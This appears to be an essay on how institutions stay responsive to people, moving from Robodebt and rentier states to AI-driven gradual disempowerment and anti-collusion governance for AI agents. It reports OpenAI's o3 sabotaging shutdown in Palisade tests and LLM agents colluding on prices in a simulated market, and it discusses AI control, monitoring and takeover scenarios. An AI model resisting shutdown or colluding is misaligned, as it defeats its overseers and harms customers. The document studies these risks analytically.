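Affluent people support policies A and B more than low-income people do, and policies C and D less. Within each pair, the policy with more low-income support is more likely to become law. But when all four policies are plotted together, the best-fitting straight line for the chance of becoming law is flat for low-income support and slopes upwards for affluent support. A researcher could easily conclude from this that low-income people had no influence.

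That conclusion would not follow, but the numbers don't show that the groups are equal either. They fit the following formula exactly, with support in percentage points:

chance = 16.5 + 0.05 × low-income support + 0.25 × affluent support

Here low-income people have some influence, and affluent people have five times as much.

The statistician Andrew Gelman put a similar objection about the real data to Enns in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026). He observed that proposals were more likely to become law when the affluent liked them better than other groups did, which sounded much like the conclusion most people had drawn from Gilens. Enns answered that this pattern was not responsiveness, because it held even for proposals that most affluent people opposed, and politicians could hardly be tracking the gap in support between two groups. But Enns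 accepts that Gilens's data cannot settle whether the government responds more to one income group than to another.

These studies also don't measure the influence of the very rich. In 2022, a family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000, which Enns compares to the combined income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Surveys also ask mostly about proposals that are already under discussion. One of Gelman's readers suspected that few proposals reach that stage without support from at least some of the top 1%. If so, the data would understate the influence of the rich. So there is little good evidence that ordinary Americans have no influence on policy, but they may well have much less than the rich.

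### Famine and ordinary hunger

Another way to judge governments is by whether their citizens survive. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, because the press tells everyone that people are starving and elections give ministers a strong reason to feed them. India had a terrible famine in 1943, under British rule, but none on that scale after independence in 1947. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people. Local officials had reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and no independent newspaper could contradict them.

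Critics have cited severe food crises in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 as counterexamples, although people disagree about whether these were famines and how well those democracies worked. The benefit of democracy also seems narrower than the claim about famine suggests. Sen himself stressed that democratic India had tolerated widespread chronic hunger. In 2006 the political scientist Michael Ross argued that studies linking democracy to lower child mortality had left out many dictatorships that performed well. After correcting for this and other problems, he found that democracy made little or no difference to child mortality. Democracies spent more on health and education, but the money seemed to help mainly people with middle and high incomes.

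These findings are compatible. A famine is sudden and easy to photograph, so newspapers and voters respond to it. A child's death from diarrhoea in a poor village rarely makes the news, and it's much harder to say which minister is to blame for it.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used a largely automated system to recover money from people it believed had been overpaid welfare benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, examined what went wrong. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview.

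Officials had long compared the income people reported with their tax records. They used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve a large overpayment. An officer checked each file, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services planned to deal with 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, mostly without officers.

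The new system asked people to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, or simply confirmed the total, it spread their earnings evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. But by law, people's benefits depended on what they had actually earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work to study and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. In a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200 a fortnight. The student had no income while receiving the benefit, so owes nothing. But the system divides the year's income of A$26,000 by 26 and treats the student as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight. At that income, the benefit would have been only A$100, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights on the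 benefit. It bills the student A$5,200, possibly plus a 10% penalty.

Students were especially likely to have this problem because the tax year and academic year don't coincide, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, whose author wrote an expert report for the inquiry. By late January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

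The software also had faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name. But fixing these faults would not have made the scheme lawful. The program divided the student's income correctly and applied the rule that officials had chosen. In engineering terms, a perfect version would have passed verification, because it met its specification, but failed validation, because the specification broke the law. The specification also matched what the people in charge had asked for, since they wanted to recover a lot of money with few staff.

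### Who could have stopped it?

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at a second ministry, the Department of Social Services, gave the first warning that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Ministers learned from a memo in February 2015 that they would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, agreed that officials should develop the proposal and work on the necessary legal changes. But by 3 March, a draft for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It left out averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. Cabinet approved the plan later that month.

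This also kept the question away from parliament. The Royal Commission thought a bill to change people's entitlements for past years would certainly have met opposition there and among the public.

Officials could also have learned from trials in 2015. Only about 40% of people made contact, so it was reasonable to expect averaging to decide most cases. But nobody evaluated the trials properly before the department launched the full online system in September 2016 and began sending 20,000 notices a week.

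The fire alarms worked almost at once. By January 2017, the press was reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of them from debt collectors. The main association of welfare charities wrote to the minister to explain what was wrong with averaging. The government attacked its critics in the media and continued the scheme. Voters re-elected the government in May 2019.

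Several other bodies had the chance to stop the scheme:

- **The Ombudsman**, an independent official who investigates government departments, opened an inquiry in early 2017. The Department of Social Services provided new legal advice that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no law. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning and said, untruthfully, that the scheme had changed since then. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information.
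- **The Administrative Appeals Tribunal**, which reviews government decisions, cancelled a number of debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The Department of Human Services took the steps the tribunal ordered in those cases and went on averaging everyone else's income. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.
- **An outside law firm** wrote in a draft opinion in August 2018 that averaging was not permissible. Officials never obtained a final version and did not act on the draft.
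- **The Federal Court** received two cases in 2019. In the first, the department recalculated the debt as zero in the hope of ending the case without a ruling. But it also asked for advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who said in September that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. The government settled the second case in November, and the court declared that averaging was not enough.

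The government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone that same month. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. The scheme therefore failed both the ministers who had wanted savings and the people who were wrongly accused.

The Ombudsman's mistake did more damage than no investigation would have. For two years, ministers and officials cited the 2017 report as proof that the scheme was lawful whenever journalists, academics or opposition politicians criticised it. They also used the report against a Senate committee that had concluded the opposite.

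The courts succeeded where the others had failed partly because the government could not ignore them as it had ignored the tribunal. But they still needed somebody to sue, and most people had little hope of building a legal case from debt notices that did not explain how the system had calculated the debts.

One explanation for all this is dishonesty. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reported on six people whom the inquiry had referred to the Commission. It found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while officials were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. The Commission did not refer the two officials to prosecutors because their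 key admissions were not admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

Without those deceptions, Cabinet or the Ombudsman might have ended the scheme early. But they don't explain why nobody evaluated the trials, why the department ignored the tribunal or why the lawyers' draft led to nothing. Holmes also blamed haste, public servants' eagerness to give ministers the savings they wanted, and politicians of both main parties who had spent years portraying welfare recipients as a burden. Critch would look for pressures like these, which can keep a process going even when different people are in charge. The individuals did make a difference, but replacing two of them might not have been enough to stop the scheme.

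The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, including that the agency now responsible for benefits should design its policies with emphasis on the people they are meant to serve. The National Anti-Corruption Commission noted that the government had since changed how it prepares budget proposals and how agencies deal with the Ombudsman, and thought these changes should be enough to prevent the same kind of misconduct. Holmes had been less confident, writing that preventing another Robodebt would depend on the will of the government of the day, because it sets the culture of the public service.

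## What happens when AI replaces the people inside institutions?

Robodebt replaced most of the officers' checks with software. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider what would happen if AI took over people's work like this throughout the economy, government and culture. They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over all three, even if every AI system did what its operator wanted and none tried to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

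1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. People also have influence simply because these systems need them. A bank needs staff and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and cooperative citizens.
3. If AI can do what people do, both kinds of influence shrink.
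4. Where a system already rewards harm to people, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others.
6. If this goes far enough, people will be unable to command resources or affect what happens to them, and may not survive.

(The economy and culture make no joint decisions, so they are not composites, but the firms and agencies within them are.)

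Suppose the regional bank wants to replace its loan officers with AI agents. At present it has to take the officers' objections seriously because it can't lend without the officers, but that changes once agents do the lending. If the bank keeps its officers on principle, its loans take longer and cost more, and customers may go to a rival that has replaced its officers. Aligning the agents with the bank does not remove this pressure, and may add to it, because managers are more willing to hand work to software they can trust.

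### The economy, the state and culture

Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people, who can pay because their own work is worth something. Earlier machines changed what work people did. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know what to calculate. An AI system that can also decide what to calculate leaves people with fewer jobs to move into.

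Companies have other reasons to switch to AI. They can copy an AI system but must train each new employee, and they pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for software. The change may also be hard to reverse. If students expect AI to assess all loans, few will learn to do it, and a bank that later wants more loan officers will struggle to find them.

People might still grow richer, through shares or government payments, while directing a shrinking share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford basic necessities. The early stages could look like success, since in one simple model wages rise at first, then collapse before AI can do every task.

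Governments need people to pay taxes and to staff the army, police and courts. A president who wants to shoot protesters has to find soldiers who will obey, but would not have to persuade an automated army. AI surveillance might also stop a revolt before it begins. Elections could continue but decide less and less, as politicians rely on AI systems to draft laws and even to explain what the law is.

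Beliefs and customs can spread even if they harm people, but they have always needed living people to spread them. An ideology that killed all its followers would disappear with them, unless AI systems kept it going. Kulveit and colleagues give an early, mostly harmless example of how AI could change culture. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Stories and posts about Sydney became training data for later models, and some models from other companies took on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

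These systems might not correct one another. If the government taxed the bank's profits to pay its former officers an income, the officers would rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Voters could demand a law against replacing staff, but banks that had already profited from doing so could spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

The same connections can help people, for instance when voters make a government restrain its companies, so they don't by themselves show that things will get worse. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also depends on their claim that competition pushes every system in the same direction, because companies want to cut costs and countries are afraid of falling behind each other.

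### States that live on oil

Some governments already need little tax from their citizens because they have other income, such as oil revenue. Political scientists call these countries "rentier states." If governments serve people because they need them, these governments should be less responsive to their citizens.

Michael Ross (2013) found support for this in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, where he reviewed the research and concluded that oil wealth makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. The usual explanation is that rulers with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support.

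Haber and Menaldo had challenged this view in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries with oil differ from others in many ways, which might explain why they are less democratic. Haber and Menaldo therefore looked at how each country changed as its income from oil and other resources changed, using data going back to 1800. They found no sign that resources hindered democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they thought only eight might have suffered politically.

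Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that this was true only until the 1970s. Before 1918, no country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year, and in 1949 only four did. Until the late 1960s, a few large international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Then governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and took a much larger share of the profits.

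From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so more than twice as often. The rate was five times as high when Andersen and Ross counted only countries that produced at least $500 of oil per person as oil producers.

Andersen and Ross also found that the analysis of the 53 countries had mistakenly left out a comparison with countries without oil. Most of the 53 had become somewhat more democratic over time, but countries without oil had improved much more, so oil could still have slowed democratization in the 53. Lall, who used a different method to deal with missing data, agreed with Andersen and Ross.

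This is good evidence that a government's source of income matters, because the difference appeared after governments began to receive the money, decades after companies found the oil. It also suggests that AI will make governments less dependent on their citizens only if governments can tax or own it. If they can't, AI companies will have the money, and people will have more reason to worry about the companies.

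But the evidence is about dictatorships that remain dictatorships, and it doesn't show that a democracy will collapse once its government no longer needs its citizens' taxes. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and still is. However, an oil state still needs people to run its army, police and ministries. AI could replace those people too, so it might have a larger effect than oil did.

### Automated companies with loyal AI

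Critch described a similar danger in the Production Web stories. In one version, from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, companies buy software that does their managers' work. The most automated companies make deals fastest and soon trade mainly with each other. Regulators can't follow what they are doing, and it is hard to take them to court because they sell people plenty of cheap goods. Even their own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time people try to stop them, it is too late, and the companies use up resources people need to survive, such as drinking water and oxygen.

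Paul Christiano asked where exactly these companies start to act against their shareholders. A company whose AI systems were loyal to its shareholders could automate just as fully and trade just as fast. It would then spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted, which would include oxygen if it was running out. Long before that, a loyal AI chief executive would have told the board what was happening. Christiano suspected that the story implicitly relied on ordinary failures of single-system alignment, and Vanessa Kosoy made much the same objection.

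Christiano also doubted that companies would fall far behind by looking after people. Suppose a bank has $100 billion, earns 10% a year and pays its owners $1 billion every year, while a rival with the same wealth and returns pays out nothing. The bank grows more slowly at first, but it never falls below 90% of its rival's size.

Critch answered that companies also compete on speed. At first, the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. The AI warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but none wants to slow down alone. Each AI system has done what its principal asked, as the two branch agents did when they kept quiet about suspicious applicants.

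Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a company either has or lacks. Suppose each decision preserves 99.99% of what the owners care about. Nobody would notice the loss from one decision, but after 10,000 decisions only about 37% would be left. This assumes the losses compound and nobody corrects them. Owners can change course if they can get an honest account from their AI system and have time to understand it, but in Critch's scenario, boards keep giving up that time to stay competitive.

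How much control people have to give up depends on how harsh the competition is. A defender of Kulveit and colleagues imagined two teams of people and AI systems. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week, and the other asks for the same, provided that its people stay in charge. The defender predicted that if only the stronger team survives, it will be the first one, and its people will no longer be in charge. A critic asked why both teams couldn't survive. Competing banks often do, since a slightly slower bank can still make money. The defender's model is more convincing for armies at war, where a small delay may be fatal.

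### A representative for everyone

One proposed solution is to give each person a loyal AI representative. Kulveit tested this idea by imagining that people have 60% of the world's agency (roughly, its power to pursue goals) and that corporations and states have 20% each. These numbers and the table's further assumptions about how much AI helps each group are invented for illustration.

| Effect of AI | People | Corporations | States |
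|---|---|---|---|
| Helps nobody | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Doubles only people's agency | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Doubles everyone's agency | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Doubles people's agency and multiplies that of institutions by six | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Ordinary citizens would gain if they alone had AI, but Kulveit thought it would be strange if they had loyal AI systems and the US government and the AI companies did not. If everyone has AI, the result depends on who gains most from it, and he expected institutions to gain most. A borrower who sues a bank today usually faces better lawyers, but those lawyers are human, so the borrower may still outwit them. A borrower with a cheap AI lawyer might have no chance against a bank with the most powerful one available.

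Giving borrowers AI systems equal to the bank's might not be enough either. The bank could run thousands of copies of the same model its borrowers use, all sharing information and working towards one goal, while the borrowers' representatives served people who wanted different things. Corporations also have more to gain from AI than individuals do, because a human brain is good at running one person, but a corporation has to divide its thinking among many people who misunderstand one another.

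The percentages list corporations separately from people, although people own them. If the bank's AI is loyal to the bank's shareholders, some of the corporations' share belongs to those people. Kulveit replied that the people nominally in charge of an institution often serve it more than it serves them. For instance, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects Britain's taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer has much say in how the government spends them. Someone else pointed out that kings resisted losing their power. Charles I fought a war and was executed, and James II was deposed. Owners who saw that they were losing power might also resist.

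Kulveit still thought representatives would help a little, but that people would also need something like a state dedicated to empowering its citizens. That would make people depend even more on the state, the kind of dependence his paper warned about when it discussed government payments.

In a discussion of *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, another of the paper's authors was unsure whether loyal representatives would solve people's shared problems. The author thought it depended on whether cooperation gets easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. Or they might compete to make threats they could not take back, and the states with weaker diplomats might refuse any complicated deal for fear of a trap.

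Nora Ammann is more hopeful in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, although she helped write the original paper. She argues that many deals that would benefit everyone never happen because it takes too much effort to find out what is true, agree on terms and check that others keep their promises. AI representatives could make this easier, especially if people also built tools such as tamper-proof sensors to show who had broken an agreement. Honesty and respect might then become a competitive advantage, since they help people cooperate.

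Ammann accepts that the rich may gain more from such deals, but thinks this could be tolerable if everyone's wealth grows quickly. If you have half as much as your neighbour and both fortunes double every year, you are always one year behind. This argument holds for things that people can make more of, but not for land, because your neighbour can outbid you every year.

### Everyone or almost everyone?

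The researcher Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI systems are aligned, a few people will probably gain power, rather than everyone losing it. People will stop earning wages, but some will still own the companies, and AI can invest for them. Governments can tax any income that AI systems earn for themselves. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money will still choose what to pay for. Davidson also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would compete until they had all lost control, because truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them reach an agreement. He guesses that solving alignment but having everyone lose power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

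Kulveit replied that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. People who live on investments have more to lose if the state fails them. A co-author said that pensioners who lose their pensions may starve, while workers who lose their savings can still earn a living. Kulveit also thought Davidson treated people's wishes as fixed, when culture shapes them. His example was anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan who have very little money but influence right-wing debate in the United States.

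They also disagreed about whom a government's AI systems would serve. Kulveit expected that if the systems were loyal to the state as an institution, politicians would end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems were loyal to the president personally, the country would have become a dictatorship. Davidson asked why politicians wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals, or why AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official goal of protecting its people.

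Davidson's objection weakens the claim that all of humanity will lose power. But it gives most people little reassurance, because he agrees that governments will have less reason to care about citizens whose work they don't need.

Davidson and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also question whether people need to control AI systems to keep control of what they care about. Davidson thinks aligned AI could make better decisions than people, who are often selfish and incompetent, so it could be a serious mistake not to let AI decide. He adds that because the process would be gradual, people could study it as it happened and respond with the help of better AI. Kulveit and colleagues fear that by then people may have lost the means to respond.

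In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that humans were ever in control. He points out that any one person would be helpless if the rest of society united against them, yet this almost never happens to anyone except extreme criminals. He expects AI systems to be as bad at conspiring as humans are, especially across borders, and thinks many competing systems would keep one another in check.

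Kulveit and colleagues don't assume a conspiracy. An individual worker is fairly safe today partly because employers compete for their labour and shops compete for their wages. Competition protects people much less when they have nothing to sell and no money to spend.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which the loss of human influence could reinforce itself, but few in which people might resist it. Jedlička expects political movements and perhaps major conflict, and thinks these may begin before AI can do most of what people fear. Expectations alone can have large effects, as when a healthy bank fails because enough customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money.

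This is a serious gap in a forecast about society, although a conflict would not necessarily end well for people. Timing would matter a lot, because a strike is powerful while a company needs its workers, and protesters can win if soldiers refuse to shoot them. People who wait until AI has replaced both workers and soldiers will find it much harder to resist.

### Signs of it so far

There is little direct evidence that AI has already weakened people's control over firms and agencies. Labour's share of US GDP was still about 60% when Kulveit and colleagues wrote their paper in January 2025. The share had been stable for a century, but we can't predict from that what will happen once AI can do most jobs.

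Employment figures may miss the early signs that AI is replacing people's judgment inside institutions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models, predicts that people will first compete with teams of people and AI, and only later with AI alone. If those teams work faster, they may still win business even when their output reflects human values less well. A loan officer who signs whatever the default agent recommends still has a job, so employment figures would not show that the bank had stopped using the officer's judgment.

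OpenAI's staff could press for Sam Altman's return in 2023 because the company needed them. A company whose AI agents did nearly all the work could have let them go.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend without supervision. A bank could add a simpler measure by counting how often a loan officer disagrees with the AI agents and how often the disagreement changes the decision.

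## How far do the lessons of institutions carry over?

People who compare corporations with superintelligent AI draw three conclusions. Some want much tighter control of corporations, which they regard as misaligned superintelligences that already exist. Others worry less about AI, because corporations have made people far richer without killing everyone. A third group hopes to govern AI with the laws, boards and markets that keep corporations more or less under control. But a tool that works on corporations will work on AI only if AI shares the features of corporations that the tool depends on.

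### How intelligent is a corporation?

Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence: speed, which thinks much faster than people; collective, which combines many minds; and quality, which thinks better than people. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, corporations come closest to the collective kind, though Bostrom reserved that term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than today's human groups.

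Corporations do best at work they can divide. A company can design a rocket that no single engineer could, because specialists in engines, aerodynamics and electronics each do a part. But many tasks don't divide well. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a large crowd on the internet, whose members discussed and voted on their moves.

A group can also ask everyone for an idea and use the best one. Suppose the quality of one person's ideas follows a bell curve, with an average of 100 and about two thirds of ideas between 80 and 120.

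| People asked | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |

Each tenfold increase in staff helps less than the one before. Even these figures overstate the benefit, because they assume that colleagues think independently and that the company always recognises the best idea. The company is also limited to ideas that a human can have, however many people it asks.

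Recognising a good idea can be as hard as having one. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a professional commentator at first took for a mistake. It turned out to be one of the most important moves of the game. If a company had been playing and a junior employee had suggested that move, the managers would probably have rejected it.

Corporations are also slow. They can get through an enormous amount of work in a week, but they can't react faster than the people who make their decisions. Ten people can add up a long list of numbers much faster than one person, but they can't speed up a calculation in which each step needs the previous result. This slowness is a large part of what makes corporations governable, because legislatures, which are also slow, can sometimes catch up with them.

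Finally, corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, so a company would have trouble finding staff to carry out a plan that would kill everyone.

### Which of these limits would AI remove?

If AI agents make a company's decisions, the company no longer has to wait for people, except where someone insists on approving a decision. It also loses the employees who might have refused to go along. Its ideas can be as good as its AI systems' best, which may be better than anything a person would think of.

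As long as people are in charge, they need to be able to recognise good ideas, but this need becomes a disadvantage. Managers who reject every plan they can't understand may lose business to rivals who don't, but accepting such plans means no longer checking them. The boards in Critch's story, which asked for fewer and fewer meetings with their AI chief executive, faced much the same choice.

Some limits would remain. If each step of a calculation depends on the one before, the steps still have to run in order, though each may be quicker. Asking 1,000 copies of one model for ideas may also add less than asking 1,000 people, because copies often give similar answers.

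How well corporations serve as a precedent depends on whether people or AI systems do the work. If a bank uses AI agents but its loan officers approve every loan, it still moves at human speed, and its regulator can treat it much like any other bank. If the agents approve loans and change prices by themselves, the regulator has much less experience to draw on, even if the bank's name, owners and legal duties are the same.

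### The Federal Reserve and an AI with the same powers

A reader of Raymond Douglas's *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* used the Federal Reserve to argue that institutions are better aligned than they look. The reader first compared the Fed with a current AI model, which at the time was Claude Opus 4. In this comparison the Fed seems harder to align, since researchers can copy, test and retrain a model but not a central bank. The reader considered it more relevant to compare the Fed with a future AI system that had the same abilities and powers, and expected such a system to behave far worse than the Fed, which makes mistakes but has done nothing as catastrophic as destroying the sun.

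The reader had meant this as an objection to Douglas, but had misread him. Douglas had written that people are "less than perfect" at making institutions corrigible, which means willing to accept correction, and the reader thought he was saying that people do this worse with institutions than with AI. Douglas replied that he had not compared the two. He had only meant that many alignment problems also exist in institutions, such as how to supervise work that is too complicated to check, or how to stop parts of the system from developing goals of their own. He wasn't sure which case was harder, and thought even choosing a fair standard of comparison was difficult. The reader, who had said from the start that institutions might still turn out to be harder to align, admitted the mistake.

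Douglas's doubt is reasonable. Nobody has given an AI system the Fed's powers, so the second comparison is between an institution's record and a guess. The Fed is also a favourable example, and Wells Fargo or the Australian welfare department would have made institutions look much worse. Outside checks also account for some of the Fed's good behaviour. Congress can change its mandate, the Senate has to confirm its governors, and journalists and investors examine everything it announces. An AI system in its place might face the same checks, and a fair comparison depends on whether it would and whether those checks could keep up with it.

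Neither comparison covers a Fed that keeps its mandate while AI gradually takes over its staff's work. The Fed earned its good record with people doing that work, so the more of it AI did, the less we could learn from that record.

### Punishing something that can be copied

Governments have long fought collusion, in which competitors cooperate at other people's expense, so it is a good test of whether institutional tools carry over to AI systems. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes the methods governments use and how they might work on AI agents. Most of these methods assume that wrongdoers have a reputation and something to lose, that they keep the same identity over time, and that secret cooperation takes some effort.

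Fines work only on wrongdoers that have something to lose and can't take on a new identity. They can work on simple programs if their designers build the penalty into the feedback the programs learn from. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which price-setting programs learned to collude. When the researchers penalised any program that charged more than the market average, collusion fell sharply, and with a large enough penalty it almost disappeared. But a company that sells AI agents could respond to a penalty on "Model A" by changing 1% of the model's weights and releasing it as "Model A.1" with a clean record.

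Leniency programmes offer immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for fixing prices. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest a similar offer for AI agents, with smaller rewards for those that report later. This should work if each agent cares mainly about its own results. It may fail if the agents are copies that share a goal and don't mind which of them the authorities punish.

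Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, explain the difficulty using identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If both are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to everything while Betty carries on. A court has to treat the twins as two people in the first case and as one in the second, but with AI agents it may not know which case it faces.

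Some evidence suggests that having copies affects how models respond to threats. Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which Palisade Research asked models to let themselves be shut down. OpenAI's o3, now an old model, sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 attempts. Models that resisted did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and they would never run again. A threat to one copy may therefore have little effect on a model that has many others.

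Governments can also make collusion harder by changing the market, for example by using sealed bids or stopping companies from announcing future prices. This works when competitors need such signals to coordinate, but copies of one model may settle on the same price without any signal because they reason in the same way. A new competitor can also disrupt coordination between existing companies. When Free Mobile entered the French phone market in 2012, the three existing operators, which had avoided cheap plans, launched low-cost brands. But a new bank that bought the same pricing model as its rivals might match their prices instead of undercutting them.

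### Rules with an "or else"

*Institutional AI* proposes a framework that tries to do without some of these assumptions. Human institutions rely partly on conscience, emotion and concern for reputation. AI agents may have nothing equivalent, so the framework relies only on formal rules and penalties. Each rule states whom it covers, what they must or must not do, under what conditions, and the penalty for breaking it. An instruction in a model's prompt usually doesn't include a penalty.

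The governance graph is a public diagram of the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined and suspended, and of the permitted moves between them. Suppose the pricing agents of two banks start to leave each other's neighbourhoods alone:

1. A monitoring program compares public data on the banks' loans with limits that were fixed in advance, and opens a case if the data cross them.
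2. A second program checks that the graph allows the agents to move from "active" to "warned". It then makes the change and records it in a log that nobody can edit.
3. If the agents continue, they move to "fined" and eventually to "suspended". If they compete again for long enough, they return to "active".

The designers must choose how detailed to make the graph. A graph with only two standings, "active" and "suspended", is easy to understand but treats a small pricing oddity like a cartel. One with dozens can be fairer, but it is harder to check and may have more loopholes.

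*Institutional AI* also argues that this approach suits large groups. A group of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs whose joint behaviour might cause trouble, and a group of 1,000 has almost 500,000. But designers need to check the graph only once, and monitoring work grows only in proportion to the number of agents. This seems too optimistic, because to know that a penalty is large enough, designers have to know how much the agents could gain by breaking the rule. A larger group may find more profitable ways to break it, and the monitor has to recognise them when they appear.

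### A test in a simulated market

A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, tested the graph on a market with two firms and two products. AI agents ran the firms and tried to maximise profit. In each round they decided how much of each product to make, and each product's price fell as the firms' total output of it rose. Economists call this a Cournot market. The agents could see past prices, quantities and profits but couldn't send each other messages.

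The experiment copied an earlier one by Lin and colleagues (2024), whose prices and costs show why the firms might collude. The price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity. One firm could make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse.

| | Units of cheaper product | Units of dearer product | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
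| The firms compete | 46.7 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| Each makes only its cheaper product | 60 | 0 | 70 | 1,800 |

Each firm gains 356 a round by dividing the market, and customers pay about 11% more. A penalty deters this only if its size multiplied by the chance of receiving it is at least as large as the gain. The lowest fine in the experiment was 35% of a round's profit, which would be 630 here. Colluding would not be worthwhile if the monitor caught the firms in every round. If it caught them half the time, they would lose 315 a round on average, which is less than the gain, so they would still have a reason to collude unless they expected the higher fines for repeat offenders, which were 75% and then 100% of profit.

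The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. They ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions: no rules, a written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions, and the governance graph. They rated collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) by how far the firms had divided the products between them, compared with what competition would produce.

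| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The graph reduced collusion in all six pairs. The ban did little on average, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. This is a large result, and it supports the idea that telling agents what not to do works much less well than penalising them for doing it, at least when their instructions also tell them to maximise profit.

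The threat of fines alone did not make the agents compete. The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one of these. On average, the first penalty came at about the fifth round. Every run showed some sign of collusion, though almost half showed only mild signs.

It is less clear why the graph worked and how much customers would gain. Besides the fines, the agents received a notice every round with their current standing and advice on how to improve it, which may explain some of the effect. The monitor also used much the same measures that the researchers used to rate the results, so agents could have scored better on both by learning to divide the market less obviously while still keeping prices high. The firms' total profit fell by 16%, but fines account for some of that, so we can't infer from it how much prices fell.

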